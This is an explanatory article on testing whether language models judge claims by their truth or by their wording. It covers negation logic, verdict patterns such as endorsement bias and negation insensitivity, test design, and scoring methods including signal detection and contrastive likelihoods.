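# Do Language Models Judge Whether a Claim Is True, or Follow How It Is Worded?

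## Claims, negation and the things a verdict can follow

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chat assistants run on these models, and people ask them whether claims are true, including rumours and statements about the climate. The model's verdict is its answer about a claim, usually "true", "false", "yes" or "no".

A model can give a correct verdict without judging whether the claim is true. It may answer "true" to "The Sun is a star" because of what it learned about astronomy in training, but a model that answers "true" to nearly everything would give the same answer. If a test contains only plain assertions, nobody can tell how much their wording contributed to the verdicts. Reversing a claim, most simply by adding "not", makes it possible to find out. The method requires a few distinctions from logic and some idea of how a network produces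 an answer.

### One fact, four sentences

In a study of small language models, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, pairs "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet", and elsewhere in the study writes each fact in four forms. For the Sun the four forms are these:

- "The Sun is a star" is a true affirmative claim.
- "The Sun is a planet" is a false affirmative claim.
- "The Sun is not a planet" is a true negated claim.
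- "The Sun is not a star" is a false negated claim.

There are four claims here but only two propositions: that the Sun is a star and that the Sun is a planet. A proposition here is the state of affairs that a sentence affirms or denies. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositions* lists the bearers of truth value, the objects of belief and the meanings of sentences among the word's senses, and in that usage "The Sun is not a star" would express a separate proposition. Treating a claim and its denial as sharing one proposition makes it easier to compare wordings.

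Claim polarity is whether a claim affirms or denies its proposition, and truth value is whether the claim is true as worded. The two vary independently, though people easily confuse them, perhaps because "negative" and "false" feel alike. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) labels every statement in its data separately for truth and polarity. One of its examples is the false claim that the Spanish word "dos" means "enemy". Inserting "not" makes the claim true and changes its polarity from affirmative to negated.

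Psychologists tested these four cells on human readers long before anyone tried them on a language model. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes how Fischler and colleagues showed people sentences such as "A bee is an insect" and "A bee is not a truck" and measured the N400, a brain response that grows when a word fits poorly with what came before. The response was larger for "truck" than for "insect", and it stayed larger when the sentence contained "not", even though "A bee is not a truck" is true. This early response therefore depended on the relation between the two nouns, not on the negation. Negation also causes difficulty when readers make considered judgments about truth. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes a recurring finding that people respond faster to false negated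 sentences than to true negated ones.

### What "not" reverses, and what it doesn't

The method depends on knowing that the reversed claim has the opposite truth value. Only contradictories guarantee this, which is the logicians' term for two statements of which exactly one must be true. Strict negation means forming a claim's contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting".

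Contraries are a weaker form of opposition than contradictories, because they can both be false, though they cannot both be true. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries, since he may be neither. Many antonyms work this way, and so do "every" and "no". The strict negation of "Every man is just" is "Not every man is just". "No man is just" is a contrary, and both it and the original are false if some men are just and others are not. A claim also has many contraries, which can differ in meaning, whereas all its contradictories are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Negation* (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. "No cat detests every dog" and "There is no dog that every cat detests" are both contraries of "Every cat detests every dog", but they mean different things.

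If a claim is true, every contrary of it is false, but if the claim is false, a contrary may be false as well. A researcher who starts from false claims and wants true counterparts therefore can't assume that a contrary will be true. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, started from four false claims about the climate and reversed them. Three rewrites only inserted a negation. The fourth needed a larger change of wording, and Fukushima notes that the result was a contrary and had the rewrites checked for equivalence by model judgment and by hand. "Star" and "planet" are also contraries (the Moon is neither), so swapping one for the other produces a false claim only because the person making the swap knows some astronomy.

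Even a large benchmark can rely on contraries, which are sentences that can't both be true but can both be false. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) contains about 381,000 sentences generated from WordNet, a database of relations between words. One of its pairs is "Bills are commonly part of birds" and "Bills are never part of birds". Both sentences would be false if bills were only occasionally part of birds. That possibility does no harm in this example, but it could with a less clear-cut fact.

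In ordinary English, "not" often differs from logical negation. "I don't believe it will rain" usually conveys a belief that it will stay dry, which is more than the words strictly deny. "Not happy" drifts towards "unhappy". "All the boys didn't leave" can mean that none left or that some stayed. Two negations don't always cancel, since "not uncommon" is weaker than "common". Philosophers have debated "The king of France is not bald" for over a century. Bertrand Russell found two readings in it, one false and one true, while Peter Strawson held that with no king of France the question of truth does not arise. These cases explain why so many test sentences are flat statements about one existing thing, with "not" next to the verb. That form leaves the least room for a second reading.

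### Five patterns a verdict can show

The table lists five simple patterns that a model's verdicts on the four claims about the Sun could follow. It gives each pattern's verdicts in the order true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated, false negated.

| Pattern | "The Sun is a star" (true affirmative) | "The Sun is a planet" (false affirmative) | "The Sun is not a planet" (true negated) | "The Sun is not a star" (false negated) |
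|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth tracking | true | false | true | false |
| Endorsement bias | true | true | true | true |
| Rejection bias | false | false | false | false |
| Negation insensitivity | true | false | false | true |
| Negation-cue effect | true | true | false | false |

Truth tracking takes two pieces of information, whether the proposition holds and whether the claim affirms or denies it, and it takes combining them. Each of the other patterns makes do with less. Under negation insensitivity the verdict depends on the proposition alone, so "The Sun is not a star" gets the verdict that belongs to "The Sun is a star". Under the negation-cue effect it depends on the presence of "not" alone. Endorsement bias, a tendency to side with whatever a claim asserts, and rejection bias, its opposite, use neither. (Siding with a claim is also different from siding with a person who has voiced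 an opinion about it, which researchers study under the name of sycophancy.)

In the false affirmative column, truth tracking, rejection bias and negation insensitivity all give "false". A model that rejects every statement will therefore get full marks on a test made only of false affirmative claims, such as a list of popular myths, and so will a model that ignores negation. The true affirmative column separates the patterns even less well, because four of the five give "true" there, and a model that tracks truth scores the same as one that agrees with every statement.

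Real models have come close to falling into both traps. García-Ferrero and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta that had no further training to follow instructions. Apart from a small group of sentences built on antonyms, their results sort into the same four cells. LLaMA-65B was right on 96.3% of the true affirmative sentences, which looks like excellent general knowledge, but on only 1.3% of the false affirmative ones, because it called almost everything true. WizardLM-30B, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, shows the reverse problem in a milder form. It was right on 88.8% of the false affirmative sentences, which looks respectable in isolation, but on only 53.6% of the true affirmative ones and 2.0% of the true negated ones.

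Using both affirmative columns rules out the two blanket biases but cannot separate truth tracking from negation insensitivity, which differ only when a claim contains "not". Adding the negation of a true claim helps, but one such pair may still not identify the cause of an error. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". Endorsement bias and negation insensitivity would both produce these answers, as the first and last columns of the table show. Testing a false claim about the albatross and its negation would distinguish them, because endorsement bias gives "true" to both and negation insensitivity gives "false" to both.

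Overall accuracy reveals little about what a model's verdicts follow. On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of claim, tracking truth scores 100%, and every other pattern in the table scores exactly 50%, each by getting a different half of the claims right. LLaMA-65B scored 50.3% overall, about the same as random guessing, though its answers were far from random.

The five rows are pure types, and a model may well show a mixture. Flan-T5-xxl, an instruction-tuned model from Google in the same 2023 study, judged most affirmative sentences correctly, whether true or false, but called nearly all negated sentences false. In the table's order, its answers are true, false, false, false, which combines knowledge of the facts with a strong negation-cue effect. The table also has no row for ignorance of the facts. A model that classifies the Sun as a planet could handle "not" perfectly and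 still get all four claims wrong. To gauge how much ignorance to expect, Vicidomini had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, complete 200 factual prompts, and it produced the right fact in 64 of them. This is a lower bound on the facts it has learned, since a model may have learned a fact but phrase the continuation differently.

Those LLaMA and Flan-T5 models are old, and newer small models can do better, at least on a narrower task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) gives models an assumption in the prompt and tests whether they can judge if a claim about the same event follows from it. The word "not" appears in the assumption, the claim, both or neither. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect in all four combinations, while Phi-4 Mini, another small model, lost accuracy when negation was present. An eight-billion-parameter model can evidently combine two polarities when the prompt supplies the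 relevant fact, but this test doesn't show whether it does the same with facts it has to recall.

### How a model produces a verdict

A language model receives a prompt, such as a question asking whether a statement is true or false, and computes what text is likely to come next. It has no separate component for judging whether the statement is true.

First the software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. In LLaMA3-8B, the model that Bürger and colleagues study most closely, each list holds 4,096 numbers. The lists at any stage are the network's internal activations, and researchers can record them while the model reads a claim. They can then train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the recordings to test whether true and false claims produce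 different activations, regardless of the verdict the model gives.

After the last layer, the network converts the list of numbers at the final token into raw scores, called logits, for every token that could follow. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "True" has a score of 3 and "False" a score of 1. "True" is then *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as "False", and if those are the only two candidates, its probability is 0.88. "Logit" also means the natural logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)). For *p* = 0.88 this is about 2, the difference between the two scores. In this second sense, a logit of zero means that the two verdicts are equally likely.

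Researchers can turn these probabilities into a verdict in several ways. García-Ferrero and colleagues recorded "True" whenever its share of the two tokens' combined probability exceeded one half. This rule gives the same result every time, but it treats a share of 0.51 the same as a share of 0.99. Greedy decoding generates text by taking the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, after a setting called temperature has made those probabilities more or less even. Fukushima sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing every score by 0.7 first. In the example above, "True" would rise from 0.88 to about 0.95, and roughly one run in eighteen would still produce "False". A single sampled answer is therefore weak evidence, and it is more useful to measure how often each answer appears over many runs.

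A model may also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. The written steps become part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so its verdict depends on them as well as on the original claim. García-Ferrero and colleagues deliberately excluded chain-of-thought, arguing that models should handle negation without it. That is a fair demand, but their figures therefore describe immediate verdicts, and the same model might answer differently if it reasoned through the sentence first.

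When a model answers in free text, someone still has to decide what the verdict was. The first word is a poor guide if the question contains a negation. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked eight models, "Do you not agree with what X did?" Some replies that opened with "yes" went on to agree with X and others to disagree, and the same was true of replies that opened with "no".

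## Designing and scoring a test that separates truth from wording

The four sentences about the Sun form a small test. A usable test needs many more facts, controls on the wording and the answer format, and a score that distinguishes patterns of answers that overall accuracy does not.

### Choosing facts and writing the sentences

A test of wording should use facts that the model has learned. When a model has learned nothing about a claim, it can only follow the wording, so a test full of obscure facts would exaggerate the influence of wording. Researchers can screen the facts beforehand, but the screening can introduce bias. If they keep only the facts for which the model judged the affirmative claims correctly, some of those verdicts will be lucky guesses. The screening doesn't select for lucky guesses on the negated claims, so the model will look worse at negation than it is. Screening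 with a different task, such as completing "The Sun is a kind of", avoids this bias.

Facts can also be too easy. A model may give the same near-certain verdict however a claim is worded, which leaves no effect of wording to measure. Fukushima looked for claims on which a small Llama model's answers split almost evenly, and 16 of the 17 selected were false. In a set like that, a model that accepts a claim is nearly always wrong, so the set needs reversed versions of the claims to distinguish a tendency to accept claims from a tendency to get them wrong.

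The four-sentence design also holds knowledge constant. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test whether models recognise when an action is warranted. It crosses two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. All four questions depend on the same facts about what the tools do and what the rooms need, so missing knowledge can't explain why a model gets one right and another wrong. In the Sun sentences, "star" and "planet" each appear in one true claim and one false one, so no single word is enough to identify the true claims. Dong and colleagues checked whether wording alone could predict the answers by training a simple classifier on the text of their questions, and it did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools. The same check would suit any set of true and false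 claims.

Researchers can write the negated versions by hand, from a template or with software. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki, 2024) describes a program that blanks out the parts of a sentence where a negation could go and has a GPT-2 model fill the gaps. It produces negated verbs ("weren't cooking"), negations elsewhere in the sentence and negative prefixes or suffixes. A filter then discards duplicates and sentences that differ too much from the original, and a second model checks that a negation is present. This variety is useful because a model might handle "is not" but fail on "un-". However, a test should start with the plainest form because of the ambiguity described earlier.

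Adding "not" to a sentence changes its polarity, but it also makes the sentence longer and less typical, and models sometimes change their answers even when a rewording keeps the meaning the same. A test therefore also needs paraphrases with the same truth value and polarity, such as "The Sun is one of the stars" for "The Sun is a star". The variation in verdicts across these paraphrases measures the effect of ordinary rewording, and an effect of negation is only interesting if it is clearly larger.

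*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) shows what happens without this control. It compares an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. A coherent system's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" must add up to one, but Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Jev's probabilities also differed by 0.060 between "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing when exactly one label applies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that part of the apparent trouble with negation may be just sensitivity to wording.

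The "either Y or Z" question is a valuable control because it denies X without the word "not". If exactly one of three labels applies, the probabilities of "not X" have to average two thirds across the labels, and so do those of "either Y or Z". When Li and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to "yes" as its first word, the average fell short by 0.17 for "not X" and by 0.23 for "either Y or Z". Had they asked only the "not" question, the shortfall would have looked like a reaction to the word "not". For plain factual claims, a closed pair such as odd and even can provide the same control, because "Seven is odd" means the same as "Seven is not even".

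### Checking that each rewrite is a real opposite

A claim and its rewrite fail the check for strict negation if both could be true, or both false, in the same situation. The table gives some invented claims that look easy to reverse.

| Original claim | Rewrite to avoid | What goes wrong | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heatwaves often cause droughts" | "Heatwaves often do not cause droughts" | Both can be true, if many heatwaves do and many don't | "Heatwaves do not often cause droughts" |
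| "The bridge closed because of the storm" | "The bridge did not close because of the storm" | It can mean that the bridge stayed open, or that it closed for another reason | "The storm did not cause the bridge to close" |
| "The city has stopped adding fluoride to its water" | "The city has not stopped adding fluoride to its water" | Both take for granted that the city once added it | Use "The city adds fluoride to its water" and its negation |
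| "The drug has no effect" | "The drug does not have no effect" | The double negative is hard to read | "The drug has an effect" |

Software won't reliably catch these problems. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki's program turned "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests" into "They didn't care for cooking dinner and serving it to their guests". The new sentence is close to the original and contains a negation, as the filter requires, but people can cook a dinner without enjoying it, so both sentences may be true. Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki warn that a negation may keep or invert a label, depending on the task.

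A language model can serve as a further check on whether paired claims are opposed, but human approval still seems indispensable because the model may share the weakness under test. A model that handles "not" badly will also judge oppositions badly. The model that Fukushima used to check his climate rewrites judged each pair to be opposed in only 70–85% of calls.

The subject matter can also introduce double negatives. Two of Li and colleagues' labels were "contradiction" and "negative", and "not contradiction" is hard to parse. When they repeated the analysis without those labels, Qwen3.8-27B's average violation rose from 0.293 to 0.385, so double negatives had not caused the violations.

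### Balancing the answer format

A model's answer of "true" can depend on its verdict, on the word itself, and on whether that option is printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these influences by reversing them one at a time. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas.

Suppose a model judging a factual claim gives the verdict "true" with probability 0.9 when that option comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. The average, 0.8, estimates the verdict without the effect of position, and the difference, 0.2, measures that effect. Replacing the words with the letters A and B, and swapping which letter stands for "true", cancels any bias toward a word or letter in the same way. A full design tests every claim with every combination of order and labelling.

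After all this balancing, a preference for the affirmative verdict itself remains, and simpler checks can miss it. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nearly matching answers when Huang changed "approve" to "oppose", with a contrast of only −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet its preference for the affirmative verdict was 0.42 in the design with neutral labels, so a test that reverses the question still needs to balance the answers.

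### Counting claims, not answers

Researchers who collect thousands of answers from a handful of claims shouldn't treat every answer as independent, because the resulting intervals will be too narrow. Suppose a test has 20 claims of one kind and 100 answers to each. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of at most 0.011 for the share of "true" verdicts. But if that share varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for claims of this kind in general is 0.3/√20, or 0.067, about six times as large. Collecting more answers makes the estimate for each of the 20 claims more precise, but doesn't show how the model would judge other claims of the same kind.

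The usual solution is a bootstrap over claims. A program draws claims at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, keeping each claim's answers and rewrites together, and then recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. Li and colleagues did this with 5,000 repetitions, and Fukushima also resampled whole claims. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based each interval on at most eighteen dilemmas.

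### Four coefficients for four kinds of claim

The score has to summarise how P("true"), the probability of the verdict "true", varies over the four kinds of claim. Let *t* be +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for an affirmative claim and −1 for a negated one. Then:

logit P("true") = b0 + bT·*t* + bN·*n* + bTN·*t*·*n*

The product *t*·*n* has a simple meaning. It is +1 for "The Sun is a star" and for "The Sun is not a star", and −1 for both sentences about planets. It thus records whether the underlying proposition holds, whatever the sentence does with it. Each coefficient corresponds to one of the patterns in the earlier table:

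- b0 shifts all four kinds of claim equally. A positive value indicates endorsement bias and a negative one rejection bias.
- bT measures truth tracking, because it raises true claims and lowers false ones.
- bN measures the negation-cue effect. It is positive when negated claims get "true" less often than affirmative ones, regardless of their truth.
- bTN measures negation insensitivity, because it makes the verdict follow the proposition and disregard "not".

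The model uses logits because effects that add together in the two tokens' raw scores also add together in the logit, whereas the same shift in raw scores changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1.

An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a model gives these probabilities, averaged over paraphrases and answer formats:

| Kind of claim | *t* | *n* | *t*·*n* | P("true") | Logit |
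|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.90 | 2.197 |
| False affirmative | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| True negated | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.80 | 1.386 |
| False negated | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.60 | 0.405 |

Each of the columns *t*, *n* and *t*·*n* sums to zero. Adding up the four logits therefore cancels every term except b0, which appears four times. Multiplying each logit by its value of *t* before adding isolates bT, and the other two columns isolate bN and bTN:

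- b0 = (2.197 + 0.000 + 1.386 + 0.405)/4 = 1.00
- bT = (2.197 − 0.000 + 1.386 − 0.405)/4 = 0.79
- bN = (2.197 + 0.000 − 1.386 − 0.405)/4 = 0.10
- bTN = (2.197 − 0.000 − 1.386 + 0.405)/4 = 0.30

This model gives the correct verdict 65% of the time on average, and the coefficients suggest that its errors reflect a bias towards answering "true" more than weak knowledge. The odds that it answers "true" are about five times as high for true claims as for false ones (*e* to the power 2 × 0.79), but its general tendency to answer "true" has an even larger effect. The word "not" has almost no effect as a cue.

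bTN takes the most care to interpret. Half the logit gap between true and false claims is bT + bTN for affirmative claims (here 1.10) and bT − bTN for negated ones (here 0.49), so the invented model separates true from false about half as well when a claim contains "not". A positive bTN can arise because the model sometimes ignores "not", or because it is uncertain about negated sentences. If a model judged affirmative claims well and guessed on negated ones, bT and bTN would be equal. Verdicts on negated claims lean the wrong way, as they would if "not" were absent, only when bTN exceeds bT.

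Mixed patterns show up in several coefficients at once. The Flan-T5-xxl verdicts described earlier, roughly true, false, false, false, would give bT, bN and bTN the same positive value and b0 the negative of that value. Four coefficients always fit four averages perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the description is right. That evidence has to come from the intervals over claims and from whether the coefficients stay similar on new facts.

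Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite logits, so they must be adjusted first. A common method is to add 0.5 to the counts of "true" and "false" verdicts. Twenty "true" verdicts out of 20 then give a logit of 3.7, and 200 out of 200 give 6.0, so the size of the coefficients depends partly on the number of runs. Li and colleagues instead limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. When they narrowed the range to 0.05–0.95, the gap between their two systems shrank from 1.74 to 1.24. If many verdicts are close to certain, the signs of the coefficients are more trustworthy than their sizes.

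### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long separated how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". In signal detection theory, an observer receives some amount of evidence on each trial and says "yes" whenever it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of trial, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

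Models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. In Dong and colleagues' study, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark of whether to call a software tool. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

For true and false claims, the hit rate *H* is the share of true claims that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false claims that it calls true. With *z* standing for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the formulas are:

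*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative *c* indicates a liberal criterion, which is a bias towards confirming claims. *GeoContext* (2026) uses the same convention to score how models confirm claims about a location. The invented example gives the following figures:

| Claims | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
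| Negated | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.91 | −0.58 |

These measures are nearly equivalent to the four coefficients. If logits replace *z*, sensitivity becomes 2(bT + bTN) and the criterion becomes −(b0 + bN) for affirmative claims. For negated claims, they become 2(bT − bTN) and −(b0 − bN). The normal and logistic curves have similar shapes, so both methods lead to the same conclusion. The advantage of signal detection is its large literature, while the coefficients show the effect of negation directly. Reporting only the bottom row of the table would hide the weaker discrimination on negated claims.

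The theory assumes that a change in bias moves the criterion but does not change sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests this with models that judge whether an AI wrote a text. The experiment raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. In the 14 comparisons where answers were not already nearly all the same, the criterion shifted reliably every time, and sensitivity shifted reliably in only 3. This supports treating bias and sensitivity as separate, as a good approximation. Because the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model, a value of b0 measured under one instruction may not apply under another.

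A preference for one answer word also affects the criterion. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from reluctance to act by rephrasing "Is using the tool a wise choice?" as, for example, "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favours acting. A model that is reluctant to act still leans against acting after the change, whereas one that only prefers the word "no" now leans towards it. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, the word preference accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious once this preference was accounted for.

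The formulas above assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of trial, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found unequal spreads in three small models answering factual questions. The study took the probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. The spread differed between correct and incorrect answers in every condition, and the difference was larger in the two instruction-tuned models than in the base model. When the spreads are unequal, a *d′* calculated from a single pair of rates changes with the criterion, so two models with equal discrimination but different biases can get different scores.

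AUROC avoids that assumption. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. If every claim in the invented example scored exactly the average for its kind, AUROC would be a perfect 1.0, because both averages for true claims (0.90 and 0.80) are above both averages for false claims (0.60 and 0.50). But with a cut-off at one half, the model would label all the true claims and all the false negated ones as true, and would be undecided on the rest. AUROC therefore shows whether the scores contain the information needed to tell true claims from false ones, but it is a poor guide to whether a user would get the right verdict.

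### Negation consistency

Negation consistency, as Cheng and colleagues define it, means that exactly one of a claim and its negation holds. For probabilities, the requirement becomes:

P(*p*) + P(not *p*) = 1

In the invented example, "The Sun is a star" gets 0.90 and "The Sun is not a star" gets 0.60, which add up to 1.50. The two planet sentences get 0.50 and 0.80, which add up to 1.30. Both sums are too high because the model leans towards "true".

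This check needs no answer key. Li and colleagues summarise the results with three measures. The average absolute distance of the sums from one measures the size of the violations, 0.40 here. The average signed distance also shows their direction, and the +0.40 here means too much "true". The same-side rate is the share of pairs in which both probabilities fall above one half or both fall below it, so that a yes-or-no decision would accept both the statement and its denial or reject both. The star pair is such a case, but the word "not" still has some effect, because the model gives the true sentence the higher probability.

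The logits add up to 2(b0 + bTN) for the star pair and 2(b0 − bTN) for the planet pair. A pair's probabilities sum to one only if its logits add up to zero, so a model passes the check on both pairs exactly when b0 and bTN are both zero, whatever the values of bT and bN.

A model can therefore be perfectly consistent and wrong. The model imagined earlier, which classifies the Sun as a planet, might give 0.1 to "The Sun is a star" and 0.9 to its negation, which sum to one. A model that calls every affirmative claim true and every negated claim false, regardless of the facts, is also consistent, as is one that answers 0.5 to everything. Checking consistency helps detect endorsement bias and negation insensitivity, but it can't replace a test with known answers.

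Some apparent violations may have other causes. A system that answers close to 0 or 1 has less room to miss the target when it is right, so Li and colleagues also compared their two systems on pairs where both gave similar probabilities to the original statement. They repeated identical requests to Jev to measure how far random variation alone would shift the sums. The result was 0.013, a fifth of Jev's actual violation. They also phrased the negated question as "Is it true that the label is not X?", because English speakers often hear "Is the label not X?" as an invitation to agree.

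Simple consistency checks may be too easy to be informative about the strongest current models. Potash (2026) reports in *Latent Coherence* that seven frontier models passed simple checks of probabilistic consistency in almost all cases, and failed mainly when they had to reason through an unobserved cause.

### From sampled answers to contrastive likelihoods

All these scores require a probability. One of several ways to estimate it is to sample many answers and count them, which works with any model, including those that reason at length before answering. However, sampling is slow and imprecise. If the true probability is 0.9, the share from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.03. For one-word verdicts, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1 also multiplies all four coefficients by about 1.4, so sensitivity and bias both appear to grow even though the model is the same. Cacioli likewise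 found that temperature changed both at once in free-form answers, where it also alters which answer the model writes. Researchers who compare models should therefore fix the temperature or compare the ratios of the coefficients.

Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens removes the sampling error, but it requires access to those probabilities and describes only the next word. Li and colleagues added up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" and "no" and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. They also recorded the total probability of other words, because a rescaled figure means little if the model was likely to write something else.

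A model can also state a probability in words or numbers, but the result may differ from its first-token probabilities. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.26 less than 1 on average, while its stated probabilities added up to 0.05 more than 1. Because these biases ran in opposite directions, a researcher could not have inferred one from the other. The stated probabilities were also crude, with 70% of them either 0.95 or 0.05.

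P(True) is a widely used version of the token method. The prompt presents a statement, asks whether it is true or false, and lists the two options. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". A normalised version divides this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", much as García-Ferrero and colleagues did to obtain their verdicts. Both scores depend on how the model answers a question about truth, so a bias towards answering "True" raises them.

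*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability a model assigns to the words of a claim after a prefix such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after "The following statement is factually false:". A claim that is more probable after the "true" prefix counts as more likely to be factual.

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each prefix, add up the log-probabilities of the claim's tokens, each given the prefix and the tokens before it.
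2. Subtract the total for the "false" prefix from the total for the "true" prefix, and divide by the number of tokens.
3. Average the result over five differently worded pairs of prefixes. This is the contrastive factual evidence, *E*.
4. Convert it to a probability, σ(*E* + α), where σ is the logistic function that turns log-odds into probabilities and α is the log-odds that a claim is true before anyone looks at it. With equal numbers of true and false claims, α is zero.

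The last step is Bayes' rule, with the model's two likelihoods in place of the unknown real ones. Suppose a six-token claim has a log-probability of −12 after "factually true" and −15 after "factually false". The difference is 3, or 0.5 per token, which gives a 0.62 probability that the claim is true. Without the division by length, it would be 0.95. The division stops long claims from getting extreme scores, but it also keeps the probabilities close to one half, so they no longer follow Bayes' rule exactly.

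The subtraction is meant to cancel influences unrelated to truth, such as rare words, which make a claim improbable after either prefix. Srey and colleagues prove a version of this. If the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same average, the same standard deviation *s* and a correlation of ρ, and α is correct, the calibration error is at most (*s*/2√2)·√(1 − ρ), a limit that shrinks as the correlation rises. Their measurements fit this idea, with an AUROC of 0.69 for the contrast between the two likelihoods and 0.60–0.63 for either one alone.

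The method was tested on 48,680 short statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and science, in eight languages. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and came in twelve pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, each made up of a base version and an instruction-tuned version. The comparison with P(True) used AUROC and expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a method gives and the share of claims that are true.

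| Method | AUROC, all languages | AUROC, English | Expected calibration error, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Contrastive score | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The contrastive score is clearly better than plain P(True), but normalising P(True) removes much of that advantage. The two then rank claims equally well, though the contrastive score is still better calibrated. Part of that lead is less impressive than it looks, because probabilities near one half are well calibrated on a balanced set even when they carry little information. In Hindi and Thai, the score had its lowest calibration errors while barely separating true claims from false ones. Its calibration also got much worse when the share of false claims moved far from one half and α stayed at zero.

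The prompt format mattered more than the averages suggest. With plain text prompts, normalised P(True) ranked claims better than the contrastive score did, at 0.78 against 0.74 for base models and 0.75 against 0.68 for tuned ones. When the tuned models received the prompt in their chat format, normalised P(True) fell to 0.55, close to chance, while the contrastive score fell only to 0.65. So for chat models in their normal setting, comparing likelihoods recovered information about truth that asking directly largely missed.

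Wording may still affect the contrastive score. Srey and colleagues report no separate results for negated claims, and the subtraction removes only effects that are the same under both prefixes. For example, a model might assign "not" a higher probability after "factually false" than after "factually true", which would make negated claims score too low whether they are true or false. *E* is on the log-odds scale, so it can replace the logit in the four-coefficient model. Scoring all four kinds of claim would then show whether bN and bTN are close to zero.

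## What models answer when a claim is negated

Most experiments on negation have a model complete a negated sentence or answer a negated question, and check whether "not" changes the reply. They don't have the model judge whether a negated claim is true, which is a different task. To complete "The Sun is not a ...", the model has to find one of many correct words while avoiding "star", which the rest of the sentence makes likely. To judge "The Sun is not a star", it only has to reverse its judgment of "The Sun is a star". A model could succeed at one task and fail at the other, so a wrong completion doesn't prove that it would also misjudge the finished sentence.

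### From unfinished sentences to verdicts

Early tests asked models to complete sentences. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave models such as BERT, a small network that fills in blanks in a text, pairs like "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". The models tended to produce both a fact and its denial, a result that *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) also credits to Allyson Ettinger's 2020 work. This looks like insensitivity to negation, though the researchers had not asked the models whether either sentence was true.

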